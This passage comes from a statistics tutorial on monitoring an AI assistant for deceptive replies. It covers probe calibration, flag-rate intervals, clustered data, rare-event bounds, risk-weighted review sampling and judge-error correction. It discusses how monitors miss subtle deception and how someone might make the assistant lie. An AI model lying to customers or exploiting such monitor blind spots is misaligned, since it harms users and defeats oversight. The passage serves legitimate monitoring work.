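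A Brier score means little without such a comparison. If 1% of traffic is deceptive, giving every item a score of 0.01 would produce a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent but reflects only how rare deception is.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the mean score $\bar s_m$ and the positive share $\bar y_m$ in each bin, weighted by the bin's size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|\bar y_m-\bar s_m|.$$

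The calibration error for the table is 0.054. If the engineers merged all five bins into one, it would fall to 0.018, because scores that are too high at the top would offset scores that are too low at the bottom. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For one image classifier, the error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice as high.

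Chance raises ECE in small samples. Even if the probe were perfectly calibrated, the shares in the table would differ a little from the scores, and ECE counts every difference as positive. The ECE of a perfectly calibrated probe would average about 0.03 with five bins of 80 and about 0.09 with fifty bins of eight. An operator can estimate this baseline, and compare the observed ECE with it, by repeatedly drawing artificial labels with the scores as true probabilities and computing ECE each time.

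Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used such simulations to see how much miscalibration a test could detect. The test needed more than 10,000 samples to detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 it could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The best number of bins depends on the sample size, and Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises their upper bound on the bias.

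*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by fitting a recalibration function on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves the scores on the rest. A poor fit can then only lower the estimated error. This makes the estimate safer to use as evidence of miscalibration, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the scores are calibrated.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labelled data to learn a function that converts scores into probabilities. The simplest methods convert a score $s$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, adjust the log-odds, and convert the result back to a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

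**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds $z$ by a single number $T$, giving $\sigma(z/T)$. The operator chooses the $T$ that makes the observed labels most probable. For the table, $T$ is about 1.5, which lowers 0.98 to 0.93 and 0.85 to 0.76, and raises 0.06 to 0.14. A score of 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling cannot correct a probe whose scores are all too high.

**Platt scaling** converts a score $z$ into a probability $\sigma(az+b)$ by fitting a slope $a$ and a shift $b$. It assumes that a curve of this shape describes the relation between score and probability.

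**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and averages the labels of neighbouring cases whenever they break that rule. If six replies, in order of score, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so it replaces both with 0.5, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method is risky on a sample this small because it assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which six replies cannot justify.

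*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared the methods on image and document classifiers. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, temperature scaling reduced it from 8.0% to 4.1%. These networks are old, and Roelofs and colleagues warn that bias in ECE may have affected the comparison. The results are convincing evidence of the large improvements but not of small differences between methods.

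A method that assumes more about the curve needs fewer labels. In the running example, temperature scaling uses all 400 labels to estimate the probability for a score of 0.98 and gives a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 0.96. The top bin uses only its own 80 labels, so its interval is wider, 0.81 to 0.95. The narrower interval is trustworthy only if temperature scaling assumes the right shape for the curve.

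According to Kumar and colleagues, methods such as Platt scaling need a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, provided that some curve in the family fits well enough. They find that estimating each of $B$ bins separately takes $B$ times as many. For example, if a share is near one half, an interval of plus or minus five percentage points takes about 385 labels, so ten bins would need about 3,850. Isotonic regression on continuous scores improves more slowly as labels are added. According to theory cited by Dimitriadis and colleagues, its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for Platt or temperature scaling.

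With a few hundred labels, an operator should usually start with temperature or Platt scaling, and consider isotonic regression once there are thousands. These totals assume a reasonable number of both deceptive and non-deceptive replies. If only five of ten thousand labelled replies are deceptive, the operator learns very little about how deceptive replies score. The operator also needs labelled replies held out from fitting to check the result.

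### When positive cases are rarer in traffic

Recalibration gives probabilities for a population like the labelled set, in which half the replies are deceptive. In the running case, only 1% of the traffic is. Bayes' rule shows how to convert between them. Let $D$ stand for deceptive, $H$ for honest, and $\pi$ for the share of deceptive replies in the labelled set. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid s)}{P(H\mid s)} = \frac{f(s\mid D)}{f(s\mid H)}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

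where $f(s\mid D)$ and $f(s\mid H)$ describe how often deceptive and honest replies get the score $s$. If those two distributions are the same in the traffic, where the share is $\pi'$, only the last factor changes. Dividing the equation for the traffic by the equation for the labelled set gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the labelled set. The prior odds in that set are 1 to 1, so the score multiplies the prior odds by 9. In the traffic, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same score gives odds of $9 \times \frac{1}{99} = 0.091$, or a probability of 8.3%.

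Counting replies gives the same answer. The top bin of the table contains 72 of the 200 deceptive replies (36%) and 8 of the 200 honest ones (4%). A week's traffic has 20 deceptive and 1,980 honest replies, so the operator should expect about 7 deceptive and 79 honest replies in that bin, or about one deceptive reply in twelve.

Applying the same conversion to the top bin's interval of 0.81 to 0.95 gives a range of about 4% to 16% in the traffic. The range is wide mostly because the bin contains only eight honest replies. It also assumes the prevalence is exactly 1%. If the prevalence were 2%, the same score would correspond to 15.5%. Estimating the prevalence from imperfect flags needs a separate correction.

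The formula assumes that scores within each class have the same distribution in deployment as in the labelled set. This could fail if engineers wrote blatant lies for the labelled set while real deceptive replies are subtle. If only 12% of real deceptive replies scored in the top range, instead of 36%, a reply in that range would have a 2.9% chance of being deceptive. The scores of honest replies can change too, perhaps because customers start asking for fiction that the probe scores like deception.

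Operators can partly check the assumption without new labels. The middle bin contains 20% of the deceptive replies and 20% of the honest ones, so about 20% of the traffic should score in that range however common deception is. If the actual figure is 35%, at least one distribution has changed. A figure of 20% would not prove that both are unchanged, because there are too few deceptive replies to affect it much.

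### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested how well a recalibrated signal carries over to new kinds of questions, in order to estimate how often a model answers correctly on unlabelled traffic.

For each token of an answer, the method computes entropy from the 20 most likely next tokens, which many commercial interfaces report. The main version summarises the resulting series with ten features: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, five quantiles, skewness and kurtosis (two measures of the distribution's shape). A fuller version has 17 features, adding the summed entropy and measures based on token probabilities. A small classifier turns the features into a probability that the answer is correct. The average of these probabilities over a domain, such as one topic, is the estimated accuracy for that domain.

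Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of science and mathematics questions. GSM8K, SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic contain elementary word problems, and the harder sets are MATH, TheoremQA, SciBench, MatSciBench, OlympiadBench, LiveMathBench and GPQA. They trained the classifier on every possible group of one to four sets and tested it each time on the remaining sets.

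The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy for four of the models. The last column shows the median gap when the classifier trained on nine sets and estimated the tenth.

| Model | Trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench | Trained on MATH and SciBench | Trained on the nine other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
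| Qwen3 8B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The GPT-OSS results are another example of good ranking without good calibration. After training on nine sets, the classifier ordered the domains by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but its typical error on the remaining set was 20 percentage points. Isotonic calibration barely changed the median error across the study. That makes sense, because it used labels from the training sets, which contain no information about how a new domain differs.

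The mix of training questions mattered far more than the choice of classifier. With one training set, the median error ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 across models, and with four it ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. Training on easy and hard questions together worked best. Training on hard questions alone worked badly, probably because the classifier had too few examples of success to learn from.

The results also suggest that the distribution of scores within each class changes between datasets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the tenth percentile of entropy separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 on MATH and 0.71 on GSM8K. AUROC does not depend on the share of correct answers, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the gap. Unless the gap is due to sampling noise, the entropy of right answers, wrong answers or both must be distributed differently in the two datasets. The odds formula cannot correct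 for such a difference.

For the same reason, an interval for estimated accuracy must be based on variation between domains. Suppose the classifier estimates that the assistant answers 80% of 1,000 refund questions correctly. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. But if refund questions make the model's entropy misleading, the error shifts all 1,000 estimates in the same direction, and adding more refund questions would not average it out.

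A better interval uses the errors on domains that the classifier was not trained on. If a new domain is exchangeable with ten tested ones, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its error is larger than all of theirs. An interval that extends above and below the estimate by the largest of the ten errors therefore has about 91% coverage. This figure is only approximate for *Entropy Sentinel*, because each test used a slightly different classifier and because the ten sets are not fully separate (GSM-Symbolic consists of altered GSM8K questions). The study compared more than 160,000 configurations, but they all reuse the same ten sets. None of these sets resembles customer service, where many questions have no single correct answer. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend using the estimates mainly to decide which traffic to inspect first.

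### Errors in the labels

Every method so far relies on labels, which often come from another model. In *Entropy Sentinel*, a language model decided whether each answer matched the reference, and it agreed with human judgement on 97% of 300 audited cases. The 3% disagreement rate is as large as the smallest error in the table above.

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automated judges of correctness, including simple methods such as word matching. Only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human judgments. To see how much this matters, they labelled answers from four models by hand and compared seven uncertainty scores, first with the human labels and then with automated ones.

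If a judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they shrink every AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of the answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a score with a true AUROC of 0.92 would have a measured AUROC of 0.84, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.69 would have a measured AUROC of 0.65. The better score's AUROC drops more but is still higher.

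Ilia and Aziz also found changes in how the scores ranked. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, verbal confidence was the best score under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Labels from medium-quality judges lowered its AUROC by 0.22 on average, but lowered the worst score's by only 0.05, from 0.69, so most of the gap between them disappeared. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy ranked last under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under labels from bad judges, its AUROC rose by 0.29 on average, and it usually ranked first.

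Such reversals can happen when a judge's mistakes depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Answer length is one example, which Ilia and Aziz take from Santilli and colleagues. A long answer tends to have a low total probability, because each token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If the judge also wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, low probability will seem to predict errors better than it does.

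Part of the best scores' decline may be a selection effect. Ilia and Aziz picked the best score using about 100 human-labelled answers for each combination of model and question set, so the score they picked probably benefited from some luck. They saw similar patterns when they repeated the analysis on random subsamples, but subsampling does not remove the effect. However, a selection effect can't easily explain a score moving from last place to first.

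A judge can agree closely with people overall and still give an unfair comparison of uncertainty scores. Judges with F1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9 varied in how well they reproduced the ranking of uncertainty scores under human labels. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, so it does not reflect whether the mistakes fall on confident or unconfident answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend having people label a sample and comparing the rankings under both sets of labels. In their experiments, even a small number of human labels could separate good judges from bad ones. For the assistant, a random sample of 100 replies would contain about one deceptive reply, so the operator would have to draw more heavily from the high-scoring replies and weight the results to match the traffic.

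## Putting an interval on a rate across traffic

An operator must decide what to count before turning flags on single replies into a rate. In the running case, the judge flags 40 of 2,000 replies. Suppose these flags fall in twelve of the 200 conversations, with five flagged replies in each of four conversations, three in each of another four, and two in each of the remaining four. Suppose also that eight of the 160 customers who took part received a flagged reply, and that a probe working on single tokens marks 900 of the week's 300,000 tokens.

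| Unit | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.3% | How much of the text is suspect |
| Reply | 2% | How often the assistant writes a flagged reply |
| Conversation | 6% | How often a conversation contains one |
| Customer | 5% | How many customers received one |

All four rates are correct, but they measure different things, so one can change without the others. The token rate gives long replies more weight. The conversation rate depends on the number of replies in each conversation. If every reply had an independent 2% chance of a flag, 18% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one flag, as would 33% of twenty-reply conversations. A rise in the conversation rate may therefore mean only that customers are having longer conversations.

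In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that Pinterest counts views, so a post that a thousand people see counts a thousand times and a post that nobody sees doesn't count. They also describe measuring the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating post.

If the judge reads every reply, the flag rate for that week is 2%, with no sampling error. The operator needs an interval only when treating the week as a sample of how the assistant behaves under similar conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". The article is the usual starting point for error bars on language model tests, and most of its methods also apply to traffic.

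### Four intervals for a proportion

Miller recommends the normal approximation, which follows from the central limit theorem (the average of many independent draws has a roughly bell-shaped distribution). For $k$ flags in $n$ replies, with $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The standard error in this formula comes from the estimated rate, so it is too small whenever the estimate happens to be too low. Wilson's interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate $p$, and it includes every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic, with $z = 1.96$, gives

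$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count of $k$ or more is below 2.5%, or the probability of a count of $k$ or fewer is below 2.5%. The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution, $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k+1)$.

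| Flags | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 2,000 | 1.39% to 2.61% | 1.47% to 2.71% | 1.43% to 2.71% | 1.47% to 2.71% |
| 2 of 200 | −0.38% to 2.38% | 0.27% to 3.57% | 0.12% to 3.57% | 0.31% to 3.55% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.88% | 0% to 1.83% | 0.01% to 1.82% |

With 40 flags, the choice of interval makes little difference. With one to three flags, the normal interval extends below zero however large the sample is, and with no flags it shrinks to the single point zero. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 200 contains no flags 13% of the time, so the normal interval covers the true rate at most 87% of the time.

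Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against Miller's default on these grounds. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. Wilson's interval and the Beta posterior both performed well, and they recommend either.

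The main simulation favored the Beta posterior because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution used as the prior. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones. The main simulation is limited evidence about rare flags, because few rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 are as low as 2%.

Wilson's 95% interval can cover the true rate less than 95% of the time when that rate is very low. Suppose the judge flags one reply in 12,000 in the long run. About 15% of weeks with 2,000 replies would then contain a flag, and a single flag gives a Wilson lower limit of about one in 11,300, which is above the true rate. The interval would therefore cover the true rate only about 85% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) reports that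 Wilson's interval does well in practice for tiny probabilities, but that there is no known rigorous proof that it is valid. The Clopper–Pearson interval is always valid for independent replies but is wider than necessary. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) narrows it so that coverage averages 95% over the plausible rates, and finds the result better than Wilson's interval near zero.

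For a weekly dashboard with dozens of flags, Wilson's interval or the Beta posterior is enough. Clopper–Pearson is better when flags are few and someone will rely on the limit as a guarantee.

Whichever interval the operator uses, its width is hard to interpret without the rate. An error of half a percentage point is small for a rate of 20%, but it is five times a rate of 0.1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore advises setting the margin of error relative to the proportion. For rare flags, the relative margin is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of flags, and the number of replies hardly affects it. Forty flags give a relative margin of ±31%. Reducing it to ±10% requires about 384 flags, or nearly ten weeks of traffic in the running case.

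### Replies from the same conversation

All four intervals assume that replies are independent. Replies in one conversation usually aren't, because they share a customer, a topic and a history. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the flags on two replies in the same conversation. If each flag has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of flags in a conversation of $m$ replies has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the replies themselves and $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Dividing the total by $m\sigma^2$, the variance under independence, gives the design effect:

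$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

In the running case, the correlation is about 0.3, so $D = 1 + 9\times 0.3 = 3.7$. The 2,000 replies carry as much information about the rate as $2{,}000/3.7$, or about 540, independent ones. Wilson's formula with a rate of 2% and a sample of 540 gives an interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%, twice as wide as the 1.5% to 2.7% interval for independent replies.

Miller makes the adjustment without estimating $\rho$, by means of a clustered standard error. If conversation $c$ has $m_c$ replies and $k_c$ flags,

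$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (k_c - m_c\hat p)^2}.$$

For the running case this is 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.31 if the replies were independent. The adjustment varies a lot between datasets. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

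The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't require a formula or conversations of equal length. The operator randomly draws 200 whole conversations, with replacement, from the week's 200 and computes the flag rate. The operator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval, which in the running case is about 0.9% to 3.3%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports both Wilson and cluster bootstrap intervals for the same repeated trials. The bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for single models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate.

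Miller's formula and the bootstrap both estimate the variation between conversations from the sample alone, so they fail when the sample contains few conversations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this failure on mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from ten templates, intervals that assumed independence covered the true score 51% of the time, and a bootstrap over templates covered it 85% of the time. On coding tasks, a bootstrap over software repositories covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Intervals for a week with 200 conversations may also be unreliable if, as here, only twelve of the conversations contain a flag.

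Qiu's remedy is to estimate $\rho$ from earlier data and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate on samples drawn from few sources. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was as low as 76%, so the method may also be unreliable for other "at least one" rates.

An operator can estimate $\rho$ from previous weeks' data, preferably for the same assistant. In Qiu's coding data, the correlation for most systems ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 on identical tasks, so a value borrowed from another model could be far off. The interval is worth computing for several values of $\rho$. In the running case, it would be 1.3% to 3.0% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 1.0% to 4.0% at $\rho = 0.5$.

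Bowyer and colleagues instead estimate the rate and the correlation together. In their model, each conversation has its own flag probability, drawn from $\text{Beta}(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta))$, where $\theta$ is the overall rate. A small $d$ means that conversations differ a lot. The correlation is $1/(1+d)$, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.3. In their simulations of small tests with grouped questions, this model had the right coverage at every sample size, and the other methods, including Miller's clustered standard errors, did not. They again generated the data from the model they were testing, but the result does support their main criticism, that intervals can be unreliable even with many replies if those replies come from few independent groups.

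Conversations may not be the right groups, either. If one customer opens five conversations to try the same trick, the operator should resample customers.

### When the judge flags nothing

Suppose the judge flags none of 3,000 independent replies. If the true flag rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that to 0.05 and solving gives $p = 0.1\%$, the one-sided 95% upper bound. When none of $n$ replies is flagged, this bound is roughly $3/n$.

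A report should specify which bound it uses, because different bounds can differ noticeably in small samples. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of the advice that models give, found no failures in 65 responses and reports an upper limit of 5.6%, the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval. The one-sided exact bound would be 4.5%.

The bound of 0.1% applies only to events that the judge would flag, since a deceptive reply that the judge misses counts as clean. It also assumes that the replies are independent. If the 3,000 replies come from 300 conversations, with a correlation of 0.3 within each conversation, they are equivalent to about 810 independent replies and the bound rises to 0.37%. If whole conversations are either flagged or clean, it rises to 1%. The correlation has to be estimated from other data, because a week without flags provides none to correlate.

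A clean record is also weak evidence about rates much lower than $1/n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) measures this by comparing how likely a result is under an original rate and under half that rate. If the original rate is one in 1,000, a clean run of 3,000 replies is 4.5 times as likely under the halved rate, which is useful evidence of an improvement. If the original rate is one in 100,000, the clean run is only 1.015 times as likely under the halved rate. A single flag in 3,000 replies is much more informative at that level, since it is almost twice as likely under the original rate. At one in 1,000, though, a single flag is evidence for the halved rate, because three flags would be expected under the original rate.

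Estimating a rate below about $1/n$ requires more information than a count. If the event is a specific text, an operator can calculate its probability without ever seeing it occur, by multiplying the model's token probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the probability that a query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. It fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, to the elicitation probabilities of test queries, then uses the fit to forecast what will happen across far more queries.

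Suppose, for example, that 10% of 3,000 test prompts have a chance above one in a million of producing the behaviour, 1% have a chance above one in 100,000, and 0.1% have a chance above one in 10,000. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in that chance. If that pattern continues, the forecast for three million deployment prompts is that three would have a chance above one in ten, and the behaviour would almost certainly appear in deployment even though nobody saw it in testing.

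The forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that the riskiest test prompts resemble the riskiest later ones. If somebody publishes a new way to manipulate the assistant, both assumptions may fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* lists uncertainty estimates for its forecasts as future work, so the forecasts shouldn't be read as upper bounds like those from the $3/n$ rule. The paper also considers searching for prompts that trigger the behaviour. A search may find cases too rare to occur in practice, or it may cover the wrong prompts and miss cases that do occur.

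### Reviewing risky replies more often

Some labels are too expensive to collect for every reply. Suppose 20 of the week's 2,000 replies are deceptive, and human readers can review only 300. A simple random sample would contain about three of the 20. If the 200 replies with the highest probe scores include 16 of them, the operator can find more by stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups and sampling each at its own rate. Sampling 120 of the high-scoring replies and 180 of the other 1,800 would find about ten.

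Suppose the readers find ten deceptive replies in the high-scoring group and one in the other. The raw share, 11 of 300, is 3.7%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many risky replies. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic corrects this:

$$0.1\times\frac{10}{120}+0.9\times\frac{1}{180} = 1.33\%.$$

Dobi and colleagues use a version without fixed groups. They draw item $j$ with a probability $p_j$ proportional to $C_j^{\nu}(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$, where $C_j$ is its number of views and $s_j$ its risk score. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection. If $Y_i$ is 1 when drawn item $i$ violates the policy, the estimate is

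$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ cancels the oversampling, so the risk score affects how precise the estimate is but doesn't bias it. For the variance, Dobi and colleagues compute $e_i = C_i(Y_i-\hat\theta)/p_i$ for each of the $m$ draws and use

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{\hat X^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2}{m(m-1)},$$

where $\hat X$ is the average of $C_i/p_i$.

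When each reply counts as one view, the 300 reviews give an interval of about 0.2% to 2.4%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the single deceptive reply in the low-scoring group, which counts six times as much as one in the high-scoring group. If the readers had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 0.8%, with a narrower interval of 0.3% to 1.4%. That interval would be misleading, because finding no deceptive replies among 180 low-scoring ones is compatible with a rate of 1.7% in that group, or about 30 deceptive replies that the probe ranked as safe.

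In production, risk weighting raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, raising the strength of the weighting, $\gamma$, from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. They recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that yields enough violating items. When they made the simulated risk score less accurate, the estimates remained nearly unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

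### Comparing two versions of the model

Before replacing the model, an operator can run the new version on the same 2,000 prompts. Suppose the judge flags 24 of the new replies and 40 of the old ones. The Wilson intervals are 0.8% to 1.8% for the new version and 1.5% to 2.7% for the old one, so they overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for model tests, would declare a difference only if the intervals didn't overlap. This rule is too strict because it ignores that both versions answered the same prompts.

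A paired comparison uses only the prompts on which one version's reply is flagged and the other's is not. Suppose the judge flags both replies for 16 prompts, only the old reply for 24 and only the new one for 8. The flag rate fell by $(24-8)/2{,}000$, or 0.8 percentage points. If the versions were equally prone to flags, the flagged reply on each of the 32 differing prompts would be equally likely to be the old or the new one. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a 0.7% chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8. The 95% interval for the fall is about 0.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 0.02 to 1.6 if the operator ignores the pairing.

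Pairing narrows the interval only to the extent that the monitor flags both versions on the same prompts. OpenAI's flag totals for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding tasks are therefore not enough for a paired interval. It also requires the number of tasks on which the monitor flagged both models.

The interval of 0.2 to 1.4 points uses a formula by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary prompt to each of the two differing groups. Arawjo (2026) recommends it in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after simulating many methods on samples of 15 to 100. In those simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster. Bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no data never reached their stated coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, chooses a method automatically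 and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues provide their methods in the library *bayes_evals*. Arawjo did not test samples of thousands with a handful of flags, but bootstrap intervals are probably unreliable there too, because few of the replies are informative.

If flags cluster in conversations, replies aren't independent. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences, but such methods can fail when one version has no flags. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) had this problem with its cluster bootstrap and added a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two versions' labels for whole groups at a time. When only one version has violations, and they fall in $g$ groups, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^g$. So if the violations fall in five conversations, the p-value can't be below 6.25%, however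 many flagged replies each conversation contains.

To plan a comparison, Miller adapts the standard sample-size formula. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent prompts is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference on one prompt. With the figures above, $V$ is about 0.016, so detecting a fall of 0.8 points takes about 2,000 prompts and detecting a fall of 0.4 points takes about 7,800. Generating several replies per prompt reduces the part of $V$ that comes from the model's random sampling, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. It can't reduce the part that comes from the choice of prompts.

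The operator often wants to show that the new version is no worse, but failing to find a difference doesn't establish that. *SafeStart* (2026), which tests a cheaper way of running certain models, set a margin of three percentage points in advance and required the upper end of a 90% interval for the change in the rate of harmful responses to fall below it. The margin has to suit the base rate, because for an assistant with a 2% flag rate, a three-point margin would let through a version that the judge flags more than twice as often.

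### Rates for small groups

A weekly total can hide a problem in one part of the traffic, but a breakdown by topic soon leaves very few replies in each group. If the judge flags 3 of 60 replies about gift cards, the rate is 5%, with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 13.7%. The operator could instead use the overall rate of 2%, but this ignores any difference between topics.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between these. It treats the topics' true rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the topics together. Suppose that distribution is $\text{Beta}(4, 196)$, with a mean of 2%. The estimate for a topic with $k$ flags in $n$ replies is then $(k+4)/(n+200)$, as if the topic had 200 extra replies flagged at the average rate.

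| Topic | Flags | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 20 of 600 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Gift cards | 3 of 60 | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Repairs | 0 of 40 | 0% | 1.7% |

Estimates for small groups move furthest towards the average. The 95% credible interval for gift cards is now 1.1% to 5.0%, about a third as wide as the Wilson interval. A uniform prior would be a poor substitute in groups this small because it adds one imaginary flag and one imaginary clean reply to each topic. The estimate for repairs would then be 2.4%, above the overall rate, even though the judge flagged no replies on that topic.

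The example treats the common distribution as known. With only a few topics, it is hard to estimate how much the topics differ, so a full model also puts a prior on that variation and gives wider intervals. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses such hierarchical models to decide when a test has run long enough, pooling information across the questions in a task.

Pooling can also hide a high rate in a single topic, which a monitor is meant to find. If the judge had flagged 6 of the 60 gift card replies, the raw rate would be 10% but the pooled estimate only 3.8%. The lower estimate is reasonable if topics differ modestly, but wrong if somebody has discovered how to make the assistant lie about gift cards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks, fitted separate and pooled models and chose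 between them by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. An operator can make the same comparison, and should show the raw counts next to the pooled estimates so that unusual topics stay visible.

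## Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's own errors

All of these intervals describe how often the judge flags replies. To estimate how often the assistant deceives its customers, the operator also needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

Flags come from deceptive replies that the judge catches and from honest replies that it flags by mistake. Let $\theta$ be the prevalence, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The flag rate is then

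$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate. The denominator is the judge's chance of flagging a deceptive reply minus its chance of flagging an honest one.

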